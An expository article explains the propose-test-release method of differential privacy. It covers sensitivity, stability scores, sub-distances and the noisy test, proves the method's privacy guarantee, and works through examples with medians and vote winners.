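# Propose-test-release in differential privacy

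## Differential privacy and the sensitivity of a query

Propose-test-release is a method for publishing a statistic about a group of people while protecting each person's record. It works within differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Apple, Google and LinkedIn have adopted differential privacy, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 Census. Algorithms that satisfy the definition randomize their answers, most often by adding noise to a number before publishing it. Much of the field's research is about how little noise a given statistic needs.

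For some statistics, the standard method adds far too much noise. Suppose a town office holds the incomes of several thousand residents and wants to publish the median. Changing one resident's income would typically move the median by a few dollars, because many other incomes lie close to it. But in some contrived datasets, unlike those of any real town, changing a single record moves the median from the bottom of the income scale to the top. The standard method adds enough noise to cover those datasets, which obscures the median of the real one. Propose-test-release lets the office add little noise when its own data permit it, but sometimes refuses to answer.

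### What the definition requires

Exact answers to queries can reveal private information even when they look harmless. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe a company whose 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. After a 26th employee joins, the company announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can multiply each average by the number of employees, subtract the first total from the second, and find that the new employee earns $630,000.

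Differential privacy rules this out by limiting the effect of any one record on what the public sees. A dataset x is a list of n records, one for each person, and the number n is public. Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one person's record. In the form that Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, use, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

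Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Under this inequality, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance of δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome with a 20% chance on one dataset has at most a 22.1% chance on its neighbour, plus δ. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. The inequality also holds with x and y swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise.

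Differential privacy limits only the effect of your taking part, so people may still learn things about you from the results. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives the example of a study that finds a link between smoking and lung cancer. A reader who knows that you smoke will now think you more likely to get lung cancer, but would have drawn the same conclusion if your record had been different.

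The parameter δ needs more care than ε, since it can cover outright disasters. Vadhan treats it as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset. One might ask why the definition doesn't drop ε and keep only the additive term. Vadhan's answer is that no value of δ would then work:

- If δ is at most 1/(2n), one can walk from any dataset to any other in n replacements, and the output probabilities change by at most 1/2 along the way. The algorithm then behaves about half the time as though it had never looked at the data.
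- If δ is 1/(2n) or more, the definition permits an algorithm that, with probability 1/2, prints the full record of a randomly chosen person.

The parameter ε sets the ordinary limit on how much one person's data can influence the output, and δ must be much smaller than 1/n. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The inequality must hold for sets of outputs as well as for each individual output. An algorithm that prints the entire dataset beside a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ would satisfy the inequality for each individual output, because each printout has a probability of at most δ.

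Some authors, including Fioretto and colleagues, call two datasets neighbours when one is the other plus a single record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so distances under this convention and the replacement convention differ by at most a factor of 2.

The phrase "every pair" matters most for propose-test-release. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) explains that an algorithm need only be accurate on the kind of data one expects, but it must protect privacy on every dataset, however unlikely.

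### Global sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

Let f be a query with a numerical answer. Its global sensitivity, GS, is the most that one record can change the answer, over all possible datasets:

GS = max |f(x) − f(y)|, over all neighbouring x and y.

A count of the people with some property has global sensitivity 1. The mean of n values between 0 and 1000 has global sensitivity 1000/n, because one person can change the total by at most 1000.

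The Laplace mechanism, which dates from the same 2006 work as the definition of differential privacy, uses the global sensitivity GS to set the amount of noise. It computes f(x), adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = GS/ε, and publishes the result. The distribution has density e^(−|z|/b)/(2b), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A draw exceeds t·b in absolute value with probability e^(−t).

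The proof of privacy takes a few lines. On dataset x, the density of the published value at a point r is e^(−|r − f(x)|/b)/(2b). Divide this by the density at the same point on a neighbouring dataset y, and the ratio is

exp( (|r − f(y)| − |r − f(x)|) / b ).

The triangle inequality bounds the difference in the numerator by |f(x) − f(y)|, which is at most GS. The ratio is therefore at most e^(GS/b) = e^ε at every point r. Integrating over a set S gives the inequality in the definition, with δ = 0.

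The proof uses the same b for x and y. This is guaranteed when b comes from the global sensitivity, which does not depend on the data, but it is not guaranteed when b is chosen by looking at the dataset.

The mechanism is very accurate when the global sensitivity is small. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of the mean age of 10,000 people, with ages between 0 and 100 and ε = 0.5. The sensitivity is 0.01 and the noise scale is 0.02, so with 95% probability the published mean is within about 0.06 years of the true one.

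The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε for ε up to 1, where Δ₂ is the global sensitivity measured in Euclidean distance. It needs δ > 0 because a small shift in a normal curve changes the density in the tails by an unbounded factor. It has an advantage when the answer is a long list of numbers, since the Euclidean distance between two lists of d numbers can be smaller than the sum of their absolute differences by a factor of √d.

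The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, handles queries whose answer is one of a set of candidates, such as the best price for a product. It gives each candidate h a score s(x, h) and picks h with probability proportional to exp(ε·s(x, h)/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and the choice satisfies pure differential privacy.

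### Building larger algorithms from private steps

Propose-test-release chains several steps together, and two general facts make it possible to reason about such chains.

Post-processing preserves differential privacy. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then any further calculation on its output that does not use the data again is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. This holds because each set of final results corresponds to the set of outputs of M that lead to it, and the definition already covers that set. An agency can therefore round a noisy count to a whole number, or replace a negative count with zero, without loss of privacy.

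Under basic composition, if an analyst runs an (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private algorithm and then an (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private one on the same data, with fresh randomness, the two outputs together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. For pure differential privacy and two separately chosen algorithms, this follows because the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the two probabilities, and changing one record can raise the factors by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. Nissim and colleagues state a stronger form, in which the analyst may choose the second algorithm after seeing the output of the first.

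Because of composition, researchers speak of a privacy budget. If an office splits a total ε of 1 equally among ten queries, each query gets ε = 0.1, and the office must add ten times as much Laplace noise to each answer as it would if it answered only one query. A preliminary test of the data also uses part of the budget.

### The two sensitivities of a median

Suppose incomes are measured in thousands of dollars and lie between 0 and 1000. If four of seven people earn 0 and the other three earn 1000, the median is 0. Changing one of the zeros to 1000 raises the median to 1000. The median's global sensitivity is therefore 1000, the full width of the scale, and the same construction works for any odd number of people. Unlike the mean's global sensitivity, the median's does not shrink as the dataset grows. With ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale 1000, which exceeds 693 in absolute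 value half the time, so the result is useless on a scale that ends at 1000.

Nissim and colleagues, whose work first appeared at a conference in 2007, brought a more forgiving measure into private data analysis. The local sensitivity of f at a dataset x is the most that changing one record of that dataset can change the answer:

LS(x) = max |f(x) − f(y)|, over all neighbours y of x.

Here x stays fixed and only y varies. The global sensitivity is the largest local sensitivity that any dataset has.

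For the median there is a simple formula. Let n be odd, sort the values, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the position of the middle one. Then

LS(x) = max(xₘ − xₘ₋₁, xₘ₊₁ − xₘ),

the larger of the gaps between the middle value and the values on either side of it. The formula holds because one replacement can shift the median at most one place along the sorted list, up to xₘ₊₁ or down to xₘ₋₁.

Suppose the seven incomes are 18, 27, 33, 36, 38, 52 and 410. The median is 36, and the gaps between it and its neighbors are 3 and 2, so the local sensitivity is 3. Raising 410 to 1000 changes neither the median nor its local sensitivity. In larger datasets the gaps tend to shrink. With 1,001 incomes of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1000, the local sensitivity is 1, while the global sensitivity is still 1000.

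There is also a reason not to expect much less noise than the local sensitivity. Vadhan proves that, for any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm and any dataset x, the algorithm comes within LS(x)/2 of the true answer with probability at most (1 + δ)/(1 + e^(−ε)) on at least one dataset among x and its neighbours. For ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, that is about 52%. The proof compares x with the neighbour whose answer is farthest from its own. No output can be within half that distance of both answers, and privacy requires the algorithm to behave similarly on the two datasets, so it cannot be reliably close on both. The bound does not determine which dataset gets the inaccurate answer, so an algorithm may be very accurate on x if it is inaccurate on that neighbour.

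### Why the noise cannot simply follow the local sensitivity

The obvious idea is to keep the Laplace mechanism and put LS(x) in place of GS. For the seven incomes above and ε = 1, the noise scale would drop from 1000 to 3. Unfortunately this is not private. Nissim and colleagues show why with two neighbouring datasets, which for seven people look like this:

| Dataset | Sorted incomes | Median | Local sensitivity | Chance of a non-zero output |
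|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1000, 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1 |

Datasets A and B differ in one person's income and have the same median, 0. On A the middle value has a zero on each side, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the algorithm publishes exactly 0, with no noise. On B the next value up is 1000, so the algorithm adds noise of scale 1000/ε and publishes a nonzero number with probability 1. If S is the set of all outputs except 0, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Only δ = 1 satisfies this, however large ε is, and δ = 1 gives no privacy. A person who knows the other six incomes can tell from the published number whether the seventh is 0 or 1000.

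Adding a minimum amount of noise on A, instead of none, would not solve the problem. Suppose the noise scale must be at least 1 and ε is still 1. On A, the published value then lies more than 20 away from zero with probability e^(−20), about two in a billion. On B, where the scale is 1000, the probability is 98%. The definition would still need a δ of about 0.98.

The Laplace proof fails here at the step that used the same b for both datasets. The median is 0 on both A and B, so the leak comes entirely from the size of the noise. The same thing can happen with any query that is flat around one dataset and has a steep jump two replacements away, because the first dataset has zero local sensitivity and the dataset between it and the jump has a large one.

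To add less noise when the local sensitivity is low, a mechanism must therefore keep the amount of noise from depending too closely on any one record. Nissim and colleagues did this with smooth sensitivity, an upper bound on the local sensitivity that changes only by a small factor between neighbouring datasets.

Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced a different solution, propose-test-release, in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). They started from robust statistics, the study of estimators that a few extreme values barely change. Theorems about robustness assume that the data come from something close to a well-behaved distribution. Privacy can't depend on such an assumption, so they had the algorithm check the data first.

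Propose-test-release starts with a proposed bound β on the local sensitivity, usually far below the global sensitivity. To test the bound, the algorithm computes a stability score, the number of records that would have to change before the local sensitivity could exceed β. It adds Laplace noise to this score and compares the result with a threshold that depends on ε and δ. If the noisy score is above the threshold, the algorithm releases the answer with Laplace noise of scale β/ε. Otherwise it returns the symbol ⊥ instead of a number.

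## Measuring how far a dataset is from an unsafe one

The local sensitivity can change sharply when one record changes, so propose-test-release bases its decision on how many records would have to change to make the dataset unsafe. Changing one record changes this count by at most one.

Take a query f and a proposed bound β. A dataset is unsafe if its local sensitivity exceeds β, since Laplace noise of scale β/ε is then too small to mask the effect of one record. The stability score of a dataset x is the smallest number of records that must change to turn x into an unsafe dataset. Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Generalized PTR*, write it as a minimum:

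D(x) = min { d(x, z) : LS(z) > β },

where d(x, z) is the number of records in which x and z differ. If x is itself unsafe, D(x) = 0. If β is at least as large as the global sensitivity, no dataset is unsafe, and D(x) is infinite.

Datasets A and B from the previous section differ in one income and have local sensitivities of 0 and 1000, respectively. With β = 100, B is unsafe, so its score is 0. A is safe but only one replacement away from B, so its score is 1.

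### One record moves the score by at most one

For any two neighbouring datasets x and y, the scores D(x) and D(y) differ by at most 1. To prove this, let z be an unsafe dataset nearest to y, so that d(y, z) = D(y). We can turn x into z by changing the one record in which x and y differ, and then the D(y) records in which y and z differ. This takes at most D(y) + 1 changes, and z is unsafe, so D(x) ≤ D(y) + 1. The same argument with x and y swapped gives D(y) ≤ D(x) + 1.

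The proof makes no assumptions about f. Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, note that the score has global sensitivity 1 for every function. They count additions and removals of records instead of replacements, but the argument is the same. The argument also works for any other definition of "unsafe", because changing one record changes the distance to a fixed set of datasets by at most 1. An office can therefore add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the score, however erratic the original query is.

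### The median of 101 values

Nissim and colleagues did most of the work needed to compute the stability score for a median when they computed smooth sensitivity. They asked how large the local sensitivity can become after at most k changes to x. If LSₖ(x) is that maximum, the stability score is the smallest k for which LSₖ(x) is greater than β.

As before, let n be odd and let m be the middle position in the sorted list. Then

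LSₖ(x) = max (xₘ₊ₜ − xₘ₊ₜ₋ₖ₋₁), over t = 0, 1, ..., k + 1.

A position below the bottom of the list takes the lowest possible value, and one above the top takes the highest. Setting k = 0 gives the earlier formula for the local sensitivity.

The formula holds for larger k because the way to make the local sensitivity as large as possible with k changes is to open a wide gap right beside the median. Moving k consecutive values in the sorted list to the ends of the range leaves a gap between two values that used to be k + 1 places apart. If the gap is close enough to the old median, one can make the new median fall on an edge of it by choosing how many of the k values go to the bottom and how many to the top. The formula's range of t covers exactly these cases, from t = 0, where the gap lies just below the old median, to t = k + 1, where it lies just above.

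No other set of k changes produces a larger gap. Any original value strictly inside the new gap must be one of the k that changed, so the gap covers at most k + 1 steps of the original list. The changes also shift the middle position by at most k places, so the gap stays within the range that t covers.

Now take the 101 integers from 450 to 550, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The median is 500, at position 51. Neighbouring values are 1 apart, so two values k + 1 places apart differ by k + 1. For every k below 50, all the positions in the formula lie inside the list, so LSₖ(x) = k + 1.

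Suppose the office proposes β = 10. Nine changes can raise the local sensitivity to 10, which does not exceed the bound. Ten changes can raise it to 11. For example, move the values 501 to 510 up to 1000. The median is still 500, but the next value is now 511. The stability score is therefore 10, and other bounds work the same way:

| Proposed bound β | Stability score | Largest local sensitivity one change earlier | Largest local sensitivity at the score |
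|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 500 |

A larger bound raises the score but also adds more noise to the released answer. The last row shows where the score stops rising. Only 50 values are above the median, and moving all of them to 1000 creates a gap of 500. Every β from 50 up to just under 500 therefore has a score of 50, so an office that proposes 100 instead of 50 doubles its noise without raising its score.

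The score counts records and doesn't measure how far the local sensitivity exceeds the bound. If the scale ran up to 1,000,000 instead of 1000, with the same 101 values, the score for β = 10 would still be 10. Smooth sensitivity, by contrast, would change. It is the largest value of e^(−sk) · LSₖ(x) over all k, where s sets how quickly the weight of distant datasets falls. With s = 0.1, it is about 4.1 on the original scale and about 6,700 on the longer one, because the local sensitivity 50 changes away is now so large that it stays large even after being multiplied by e^(−5). Dwork and Lei similarly objected that, under smooth sensitivity, one extremely distant outlier can lead to huge noise being added to a median, even when the local sensitivity is 0.

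### Answers released exactly

An algorithm cannot sensibly add Laplace noise to an answer that is not a number, such as the name of a vote's winner. It can, however, release the answer without noise if the answer is stable enough. In this setting, a dataset is unsafe if changing one record can change the answer at all, which for a numerical query is the case β = 0. The stability score is then called the distance to instability.

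*Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) describes the same idea with additions and removals. A function is k-stable on a dataset if its value stays the same after any k additions or removals, and the distance to instability is the largest k for which this is true.

The distance to instability is one less than the smallest number of replacements needed to alter the answer. Let c be that smallest number for a dataset x, and make the first c − 1 replacements in a sequence of c that alters the answer. The resulting dataset still gives the original answer, but one more replacement would alter it, so it is an unsafe dataset at distance c − 1 from x. No unsafe dataset is closer. Any unsafe dataset is at most one replacement away from a dataset whose answer differs from the original, so if one were closer than c − 1, fewer than c replacements would be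 enough to alter the answer.

### The winner of a vote

Suppose each of n people votes for one option and the query returns the option with the most votes. A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, breaks ties. Let g be the gap between the top two counts.

The fastest way to change the winner is to switch votes from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch lowers the winner's count by 1 and raises the runner-up's by 1, so after j switches the gap is g − 2j.

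If g is odd, the gap never reaches zero, so the tie rule does not matter. The winner changes after (g + 1)/2 switches, and the distance to instability is (g − 1)/2. With 60 votes against 41, the gap is 19. Nine switches make the count 51 to 50 with the same winner, and a tenth reverses the result, so the distance to instability is 9.

If g is even, g/2 switches produce a tie, and the result depends on who wins it:

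- If the tie rule favours the current winner, it takes one more switch to change the result, and the distance is g/2. With 60 votes against 40, this is 10.
- If the tie rule favours the runner-up, the tie is enough to change the result, and the distance is g/2 − 1. With 60 against 40, this is 9.

When several options share second place, the lower figure applies if any of them would beat the winner under the tie rule. Options further behind never reduce the distance. When the top two counts are equal, the gap and the distance are both 0.

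An office can avoid working out the tie rule by rounding g/2 up to a whole number and subtracting 1, or using 0 if the result is negative. This value is never more than the true distance, and changing one vote still changes it by at most 1.

Bassily and colleagues use the gap minus one as their score, for votes cast by models that each train on a separate chunk of the data. Changing one person's record affects one chunk and can switch that model's vote from one option to another. This can move the gap by 2, for example from 20 to 18, and the score from 19 to 17, which breaks the one-step property. Dividing the gap by 2 before subtracting one restores the property.

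### Why the exact score is often out of reach

The structure of the median and the vote allows a short formula for the score. For most queries, the definition of the score provides only a search through every possible dataset, computing the local sensitivity of each to find the distance to the nearest unsafe one. If the 101 values in the median example can be any whole number from 0 to 1000, there are about 10³⁰³ datasets, and more than 10⁴³ of them differ from the real one in exactly ten places. Redberg and colleagues say the test takes a lot of computation for all but a few simple queries, such as the median and the mode.

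Nissim and colleagues constructed a query that makes it unlikely that any algorithm can always avoid the search. Every record except the first holds a copy of the same logical formula, and the first record assigns "true" or "false" to each variable in it. The query returns 1 if the copies agree and the assignment makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. If some assignment makes the formula true, changing one record can move the answer between 0 and 1, so the local sensitivity is 1. If no assignment does, the local sensitivity is 0, and the nearest dataset with a higher one is about n changes away. With β = 1/2, the score is therefore either 0 or close to n, so even a rough estimate of it would show whether the formula can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

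Other queries allow an exact but slow calculation. Dwork and Lei's method for robust regression with p coefficients finds its distance, counted in additions and deletions, in time proportional to n^(p+1), where n is the number of records. With 1,000 records, that is around a billion steps for two coefficients, which is manageable, but around 10¹⁸ for five.

The problem is harder still if the office can run the query but cannot see how it works, for instance because an outside analyst supplied it as a program. The office must then run the program on altered copies of the data. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) measures the difficulty by how far these copies must be from the real dataset, and proves lower bounds that its own methods nearly match.

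### Scores that never overstate the distance

An algorithm doesn't need the exact distance. It can use a smaller number that is easier to compute, provided that the number behaves well when one record changes. Gu and Cai (2026), in *Learning Sparse Support under Differential Privacy*, call such a number a sub-distance. They define it for answers released exactly, but the same definition works for any proposed bound. A sub-distance γ assigns each dataset a number that is zero or more, and it must meet two conditions:

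- If γ(x) is positive, then x is safe.
- Changing one record changes γ by at most 1.

γ(x) never exceeds the true distance D(x), because γ must be 0 on every unsafe dataset and each change to a dataset raises it by at most 1. The nearest unsafe dataset is D(x) changes away from x, so γ can rise by at most D(x) between that dataset and x.

The exact distance meets both conditions. A score that is 0 on every dataset also meets them, though it is useless. As long as a score meets both conditions, a low value does not harm privacy, but it makes the algorithm abstain on datasets where it could have answered.

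The median has a simple sub-distance. Instead of taking a maximum over all the positions of the gap, compute the single difference

xₘ₊ₖ₊₁ − xₘ₋ₖ₋₁

and let the score be the first k at which it exceeds β. Nissim and colleagues use this difference to approximate smooth sensitivity, since it is at least LSₖ(x) and at most twice as large. It also meets the condition on single changes. Replacing one record shifts each position in the sorted list by at most one place, so the difference for k + 1 on the new dataset is at least as large as the difference for k on the old one. For the 101 values the difference is 2(k + 1), and β = 10, 14, 20 and 30 give scores of 5, 7, 10 and 15. The shortcut costs half the distance in this case.

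### How a sudden drop breaks privacy

Someone designing a score might think it is enough never to overstate the distance. It isn't, and a small election shows why.

Suppose 101 people choose between two options, and an office plans to release the winner using the exact distance to instability. As an extra precaution, it sets the score to 0 unless the winner has at least 80% of the votes. This can only lower the score, so it looks harmless. Consider two neighbouring datasets:

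| Votes | Share of the winner | Exact distance | Score with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 to 20 | 80.2% | 30 | 30 |
| 80 to 21 | 79.2% | 29 | 0 |

Suppose the office adds Laplace noise of scale 1 and releases the winner if the result exceeds 14. With 81 votes to 20, it abstains only if the noise is −16 or less, a probability of about 1 in 18 million. With 80 to 21, it releases the winner only if the noise is above 14, a probability of about 1 in 2.4 million. Anyone who knows the other 100 votes can tell how the last person voted by whether the office releases a winner. For ε = 1, this procedure would satisfy differential privacy only with a δ above 0.99999.

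The office can keep its precaution if it replaces the yes-or-no rule with a margin, the winner's votes minus 80. Changing one vote moves this margin by at most 1. The new score is the smaller of the margin and the exact distance, or 0 if the margin is negative. The two datasets above now score 1 and 0. However, the office needs a much clearer result before it can answer, because the winner must have at least 95 votes for the score to reach 15.

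Gu and Cai faced the same difficulty with the lasso, a regression method that selects variables. Their proof of stability requires a limit on the size of the fitted coefficients, and replacing a single record can push the coefficients over that limit and drop the score to zero. They therefore divide the gap between the coefficients' size and the limit by a bound on how much replacing one record can shrink that gap.

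### Taking the largest of several scores

There may be several valid scores for the same answer, each good on different datasets. Gu and Cai prove that the office may compute them all and use the largest. Let γ₁, ..., γ_T be valid scores for one answer, and let M(x) be the largest of them on x. The proof checks the two conditions:

- If M(x) is positive, at least one of the scores is positive on x, and that score guarantees that x is safe.
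- Let y be a neighbour of x, and let γᵢ be a score that is largest on x. Then M(x) = γᵢ(x) ≤ γᵢ(y) + 1 ≤ M(y) + 1. Swapping x and y gives the inequality in the other direction.

With the median, for example, Dwork and Lei divide the number line into bins and count how many records must change before the median leaves its bin. If this takes *a* changes, every dataset up to *a* − 1 changes away has its median in the same bin, so every dataset up to *a* − 2 changes away has a local sensitivity below the bin width. With β equal to the bin width, *a* − 1 is a valid score.

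For the 101 values and bins of width 10, this score depends heavily on where the bins start. If the median's bin runs from 500 to just under 510, one change can move the median to 499, outside the bin, so the score is 0. If the bin runs from 495 to just under 505, moving the median out takes five changes, so the score is 4. The simple difference from before gave a score of 5, so the largest of the three scores is 5, which is half the exact distance.

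Taking the maximum uses no extra privacy budget, because the office adds noise once and runs one test, no matter how many scores it compares. Gu and Cai use this to avoid guessing in advance how many variables matter in a regression. They compute a score for every candidate number and test only the largest score. The usual alternative is to run a private algorithm for each candidate on a grid and split the budget among the runs.

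However, all the scores must be for the same answer. Suppose the 101 people vote on two questions, and the results are 90 to 11 and 51 to 50. The distances to instability are 39 and 0. The larger score would easily pass the test, but it shows only that the 90-to-11 result is stable. If the office used it to release the winner of the close vote, one person's switch could change the published answer.

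## The noisy test and why it protects privacy

Propose-test-release adds noise to the stability score before comparing it with a threshold. Without the noise, one person's record could decide whether an office answers. If the office answered whenever the score was at least 10, for example, it would always answer for a dataset scoring 10 and never for a neighbour scoring 9.

### The algorithm line by line

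Before looking at the data, the office fixes the query f, the proposed bound β and the privacy parameters ε and δ. These give it the threshold T = ln(1/(2δ))/ε. On a dataset x, the algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Compute the stability score D(x), the number of records that must change before the local sensitivity exceeds β.
2. Draw Z from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, and add it to D(x).
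3. If D(x) + Z is at most T, return ⊥ and stop.
4. Otherwise, draw W from the Laplace distribution with scale β/ε, and return f(x) + W.

Take the 101 integers from 450 to 550 again, with β = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The threshold is 13.12 and the stability score is 20. If Z is −2.6, the noisy score is 17.4, which is above the threshold. The algorithm then adds noise of scale 20 to the median of 500, and might publish 509. With β = 10, the score is 10, so the office would get an answer only if Z exceeded 3.12.

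The noise in step 4 has the same scale on every dataset, because the office chose β in advance. This removes the privacy leak that occurs when the Laplace mechanism scales its noise to the local sensitivity. The data now affect only whether the algorithm answers, and the noise in step 2 protects that decision.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold exists to make a release from an unsafe dataset very unlikely. An unsafe dataset has a score of 0, so it passes the test only if Z alone is greater than T. For any T of zero or more, the upper tail of the Laplace distribution gives

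Pr[Z > T] = ∫ (ε/2)·e^(−εz) dz from T to ∞ = e^(−εT)/2.

Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives T = ln(1/(2δ))/ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, T is ln(500,000), or about 13.12.

Redberg et al. and Bassily et al. use the slightly higher threshold ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 13.82 for the same parameters. An unsafe dataset then passes with probability δ/2, half of what the guarantee allows. The two thresholds differ by ln(2)/ε, which is less than one record when ε = 1 and about seven records when ε = 0.1.

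The threshold depends much more on ε than on δ. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ raises it from 13.12 to 20.03, while lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 raises it to 131.2.

### The proof

The privacy proof can't just add up the privacy parameters of the test and the release using basic composition, because composition requires each step to be private on every pair of neighbours, and the release isn't. When two neighbours have answers far more than β apart, noise of scale β/ε does not hide the difference. The proof therefore treats such pairs separately.

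Let x and y be neighbours, let S be any set of outputs, and let p(x) be the probability that x passes the test. The noisy score comes from the Laplace mechanism, applied to a number with global sensitivity 1, so it is (ε, 0)-differentially private. Passing or failing is post-processing of the noisy score. Hence

p(x) ≤ e^ε · p(y) and 1 − p(x) ≤ e^ε · (1 − p(y)).

Suppose that f(x) and f(y) differ by more than β. Changing one record of x can then move the answer by more than β, so x is unsafe, and y is unsafe for the same reason. Both datasets score 0, and both pass with probability exactly δ. They also return ⊥ with the same probability, so the only possible difference between them lies in what happens after a pass:

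Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Now suppose that f(x) and f(y) differ by at most β. Noise of scale β/ε is then large enough for this pair, and for any set R of numbers,

Pr[f(x) + W ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(y) + W ∈ R].

Let R be the set of numbers in S. The probability that the algorithm publishes a number in R is p(x) times the left-hand side. Going from x to y changes each of the two factors by at most e^ε, so their product changes by at most e^(2ε). If S also contains ⊥, the probability of that output changes by at most e^ε. Adding the two parts gives

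Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

Every pair of neighbours falls into one of the two cases, and both bounds also hold with x and y swapped, so the algorithm is (2ε, δ)-differentially private.

The seven incomes used earlier show both cases. Let β = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and add a dataset C in which one more person earns 1000:

| Dataset | Sorted incomes | Median | Stability score | Chance of passing the test |
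|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1000, 1000 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1000, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 1 in a million |

The Laplace mechanism with local sensitivity failed to protect privacy on A and B. These datasets have the same median, so the noise in the answer is large enough for them, and their chances of passing the test differ by a factor of e, the most that ε = 1 permits. B is unsafe only because of its other neighbour, C, whose median is 1000 away from B's. The algorithm protects B and C by almost never answering on either dataset.

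The proof uses only the two conditions that every sub-distance meets, so it also holds when the office tests a sub-distance instead of the exact distance.

Because the test and the release together use 2ε, an office that wants to keep its total at ε = 1 can run each at 0.5. This doubles the threshold to 26.24 and doubles the noise in the answer. The split can also be uneven. If the test uses ε₁ and the release uses ε₂, the same argument gives a total of ε₁ + ε₂.

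Dwork and Lei turned these requirements into a general definition. For neighbouring datasets, the probabilities of answering and of abstaining must each agree within a factor of e^ε. When the proposal suits the dataset, the probability of any set of answers must agree with the neighbour's within a factor of e^(2ε). When it does not, the algorithm may answer with probability at most δ. The definition does not require Laplace noise or numerical answers, so it also covers algorithms that release other kinds of object.

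### When the answer needs no noise

Releasing a stable answer exactly gives a stronger privacy guarantee than releasing it with noise, (ε, δ) instead of (2ε, δ). The score is now the distance to instability, and step 4 returns f(x) itself. Suppose x and y differ in one record. If f(x) and f(y) differ, changing one record alters the answer on both datasets, so both score 0 and each passes the test with probability at most δ. If f(x) and f(y) are equal, both datasets have the same two possible outputs, the shared answer and ⊥. Only the probabilities of these outputs can differ, and the test's ε guarantee already bounds that difference.

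Suppose an office wants to publish the winner of a vote with a total ε of 1. It can use the full ε for the test and keep the threshold at 13.12. If it were publishing a median, it would have to reserve some of the ε for the noise in the answer.

Bassily and colleagues prove the (ε, δ) guarantee with the same two cases, for neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record. They present their proof as a correction of the one Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta gave when they introduced the method in 2013. Thakurta worked on both proofs.

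### A release step with its own δ

Some algorithms test for stability and then release an output that is only approximately private even on a safe dataset. In *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation*, Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021) estimate the mean of high-dimensional data by drawing a random point near the middle of the data. They call a dataset unsafe if changing one record could alter the distribution of that point by more than (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows. Their test uses the same threshold as above, ln(1/(2δ))/ε, but they state the guarantee as (2ε, e^ε·δ)-differential privacy.

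The extra factor comes from the case in which the release is private for the pair. Write R(x) for the random point drawn on x. Brown and colleagues first exchange p(x) for e^ε · p(y), and then apply the guarantee for the random point:

p(x) · Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · p(y) · (e^ε · Pr[R(y) ∈ S] + δ).

By that stage e^ε multiplies everything in the bracket, including δ. Doing the two steps in the other order avoids this:

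p(x) · Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ p(x) · (e^ε · Pr[R(y) ∈ S] + δ) ≤ e^(2ε) · p(y) · Pr[R(y) ∈ S] + δ.

The last step uses p(x) ≤ 1. The mechanism is therefore (2ε, δ)-differentially private, and the factor e^ε arises only from the order of the steps. The factor is small anyway, about 2.7 when ε = 1. It does not appear in the basic algorithm, because Laplace noise of scale β/ε adds no δ when the two answers are within β of each other.

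### What δ means here

In propose-test-release, δ is the probability that an unsafe dataset passes the test. Dwork and Lei identify this as the threat to privacy: the noise can make the count large enough to pass when it shouldn't. If an office ran the test once on each of a million unsafe datasets with δ = 10⁻⁶, it would expect to release about one answer that it should have withheld.

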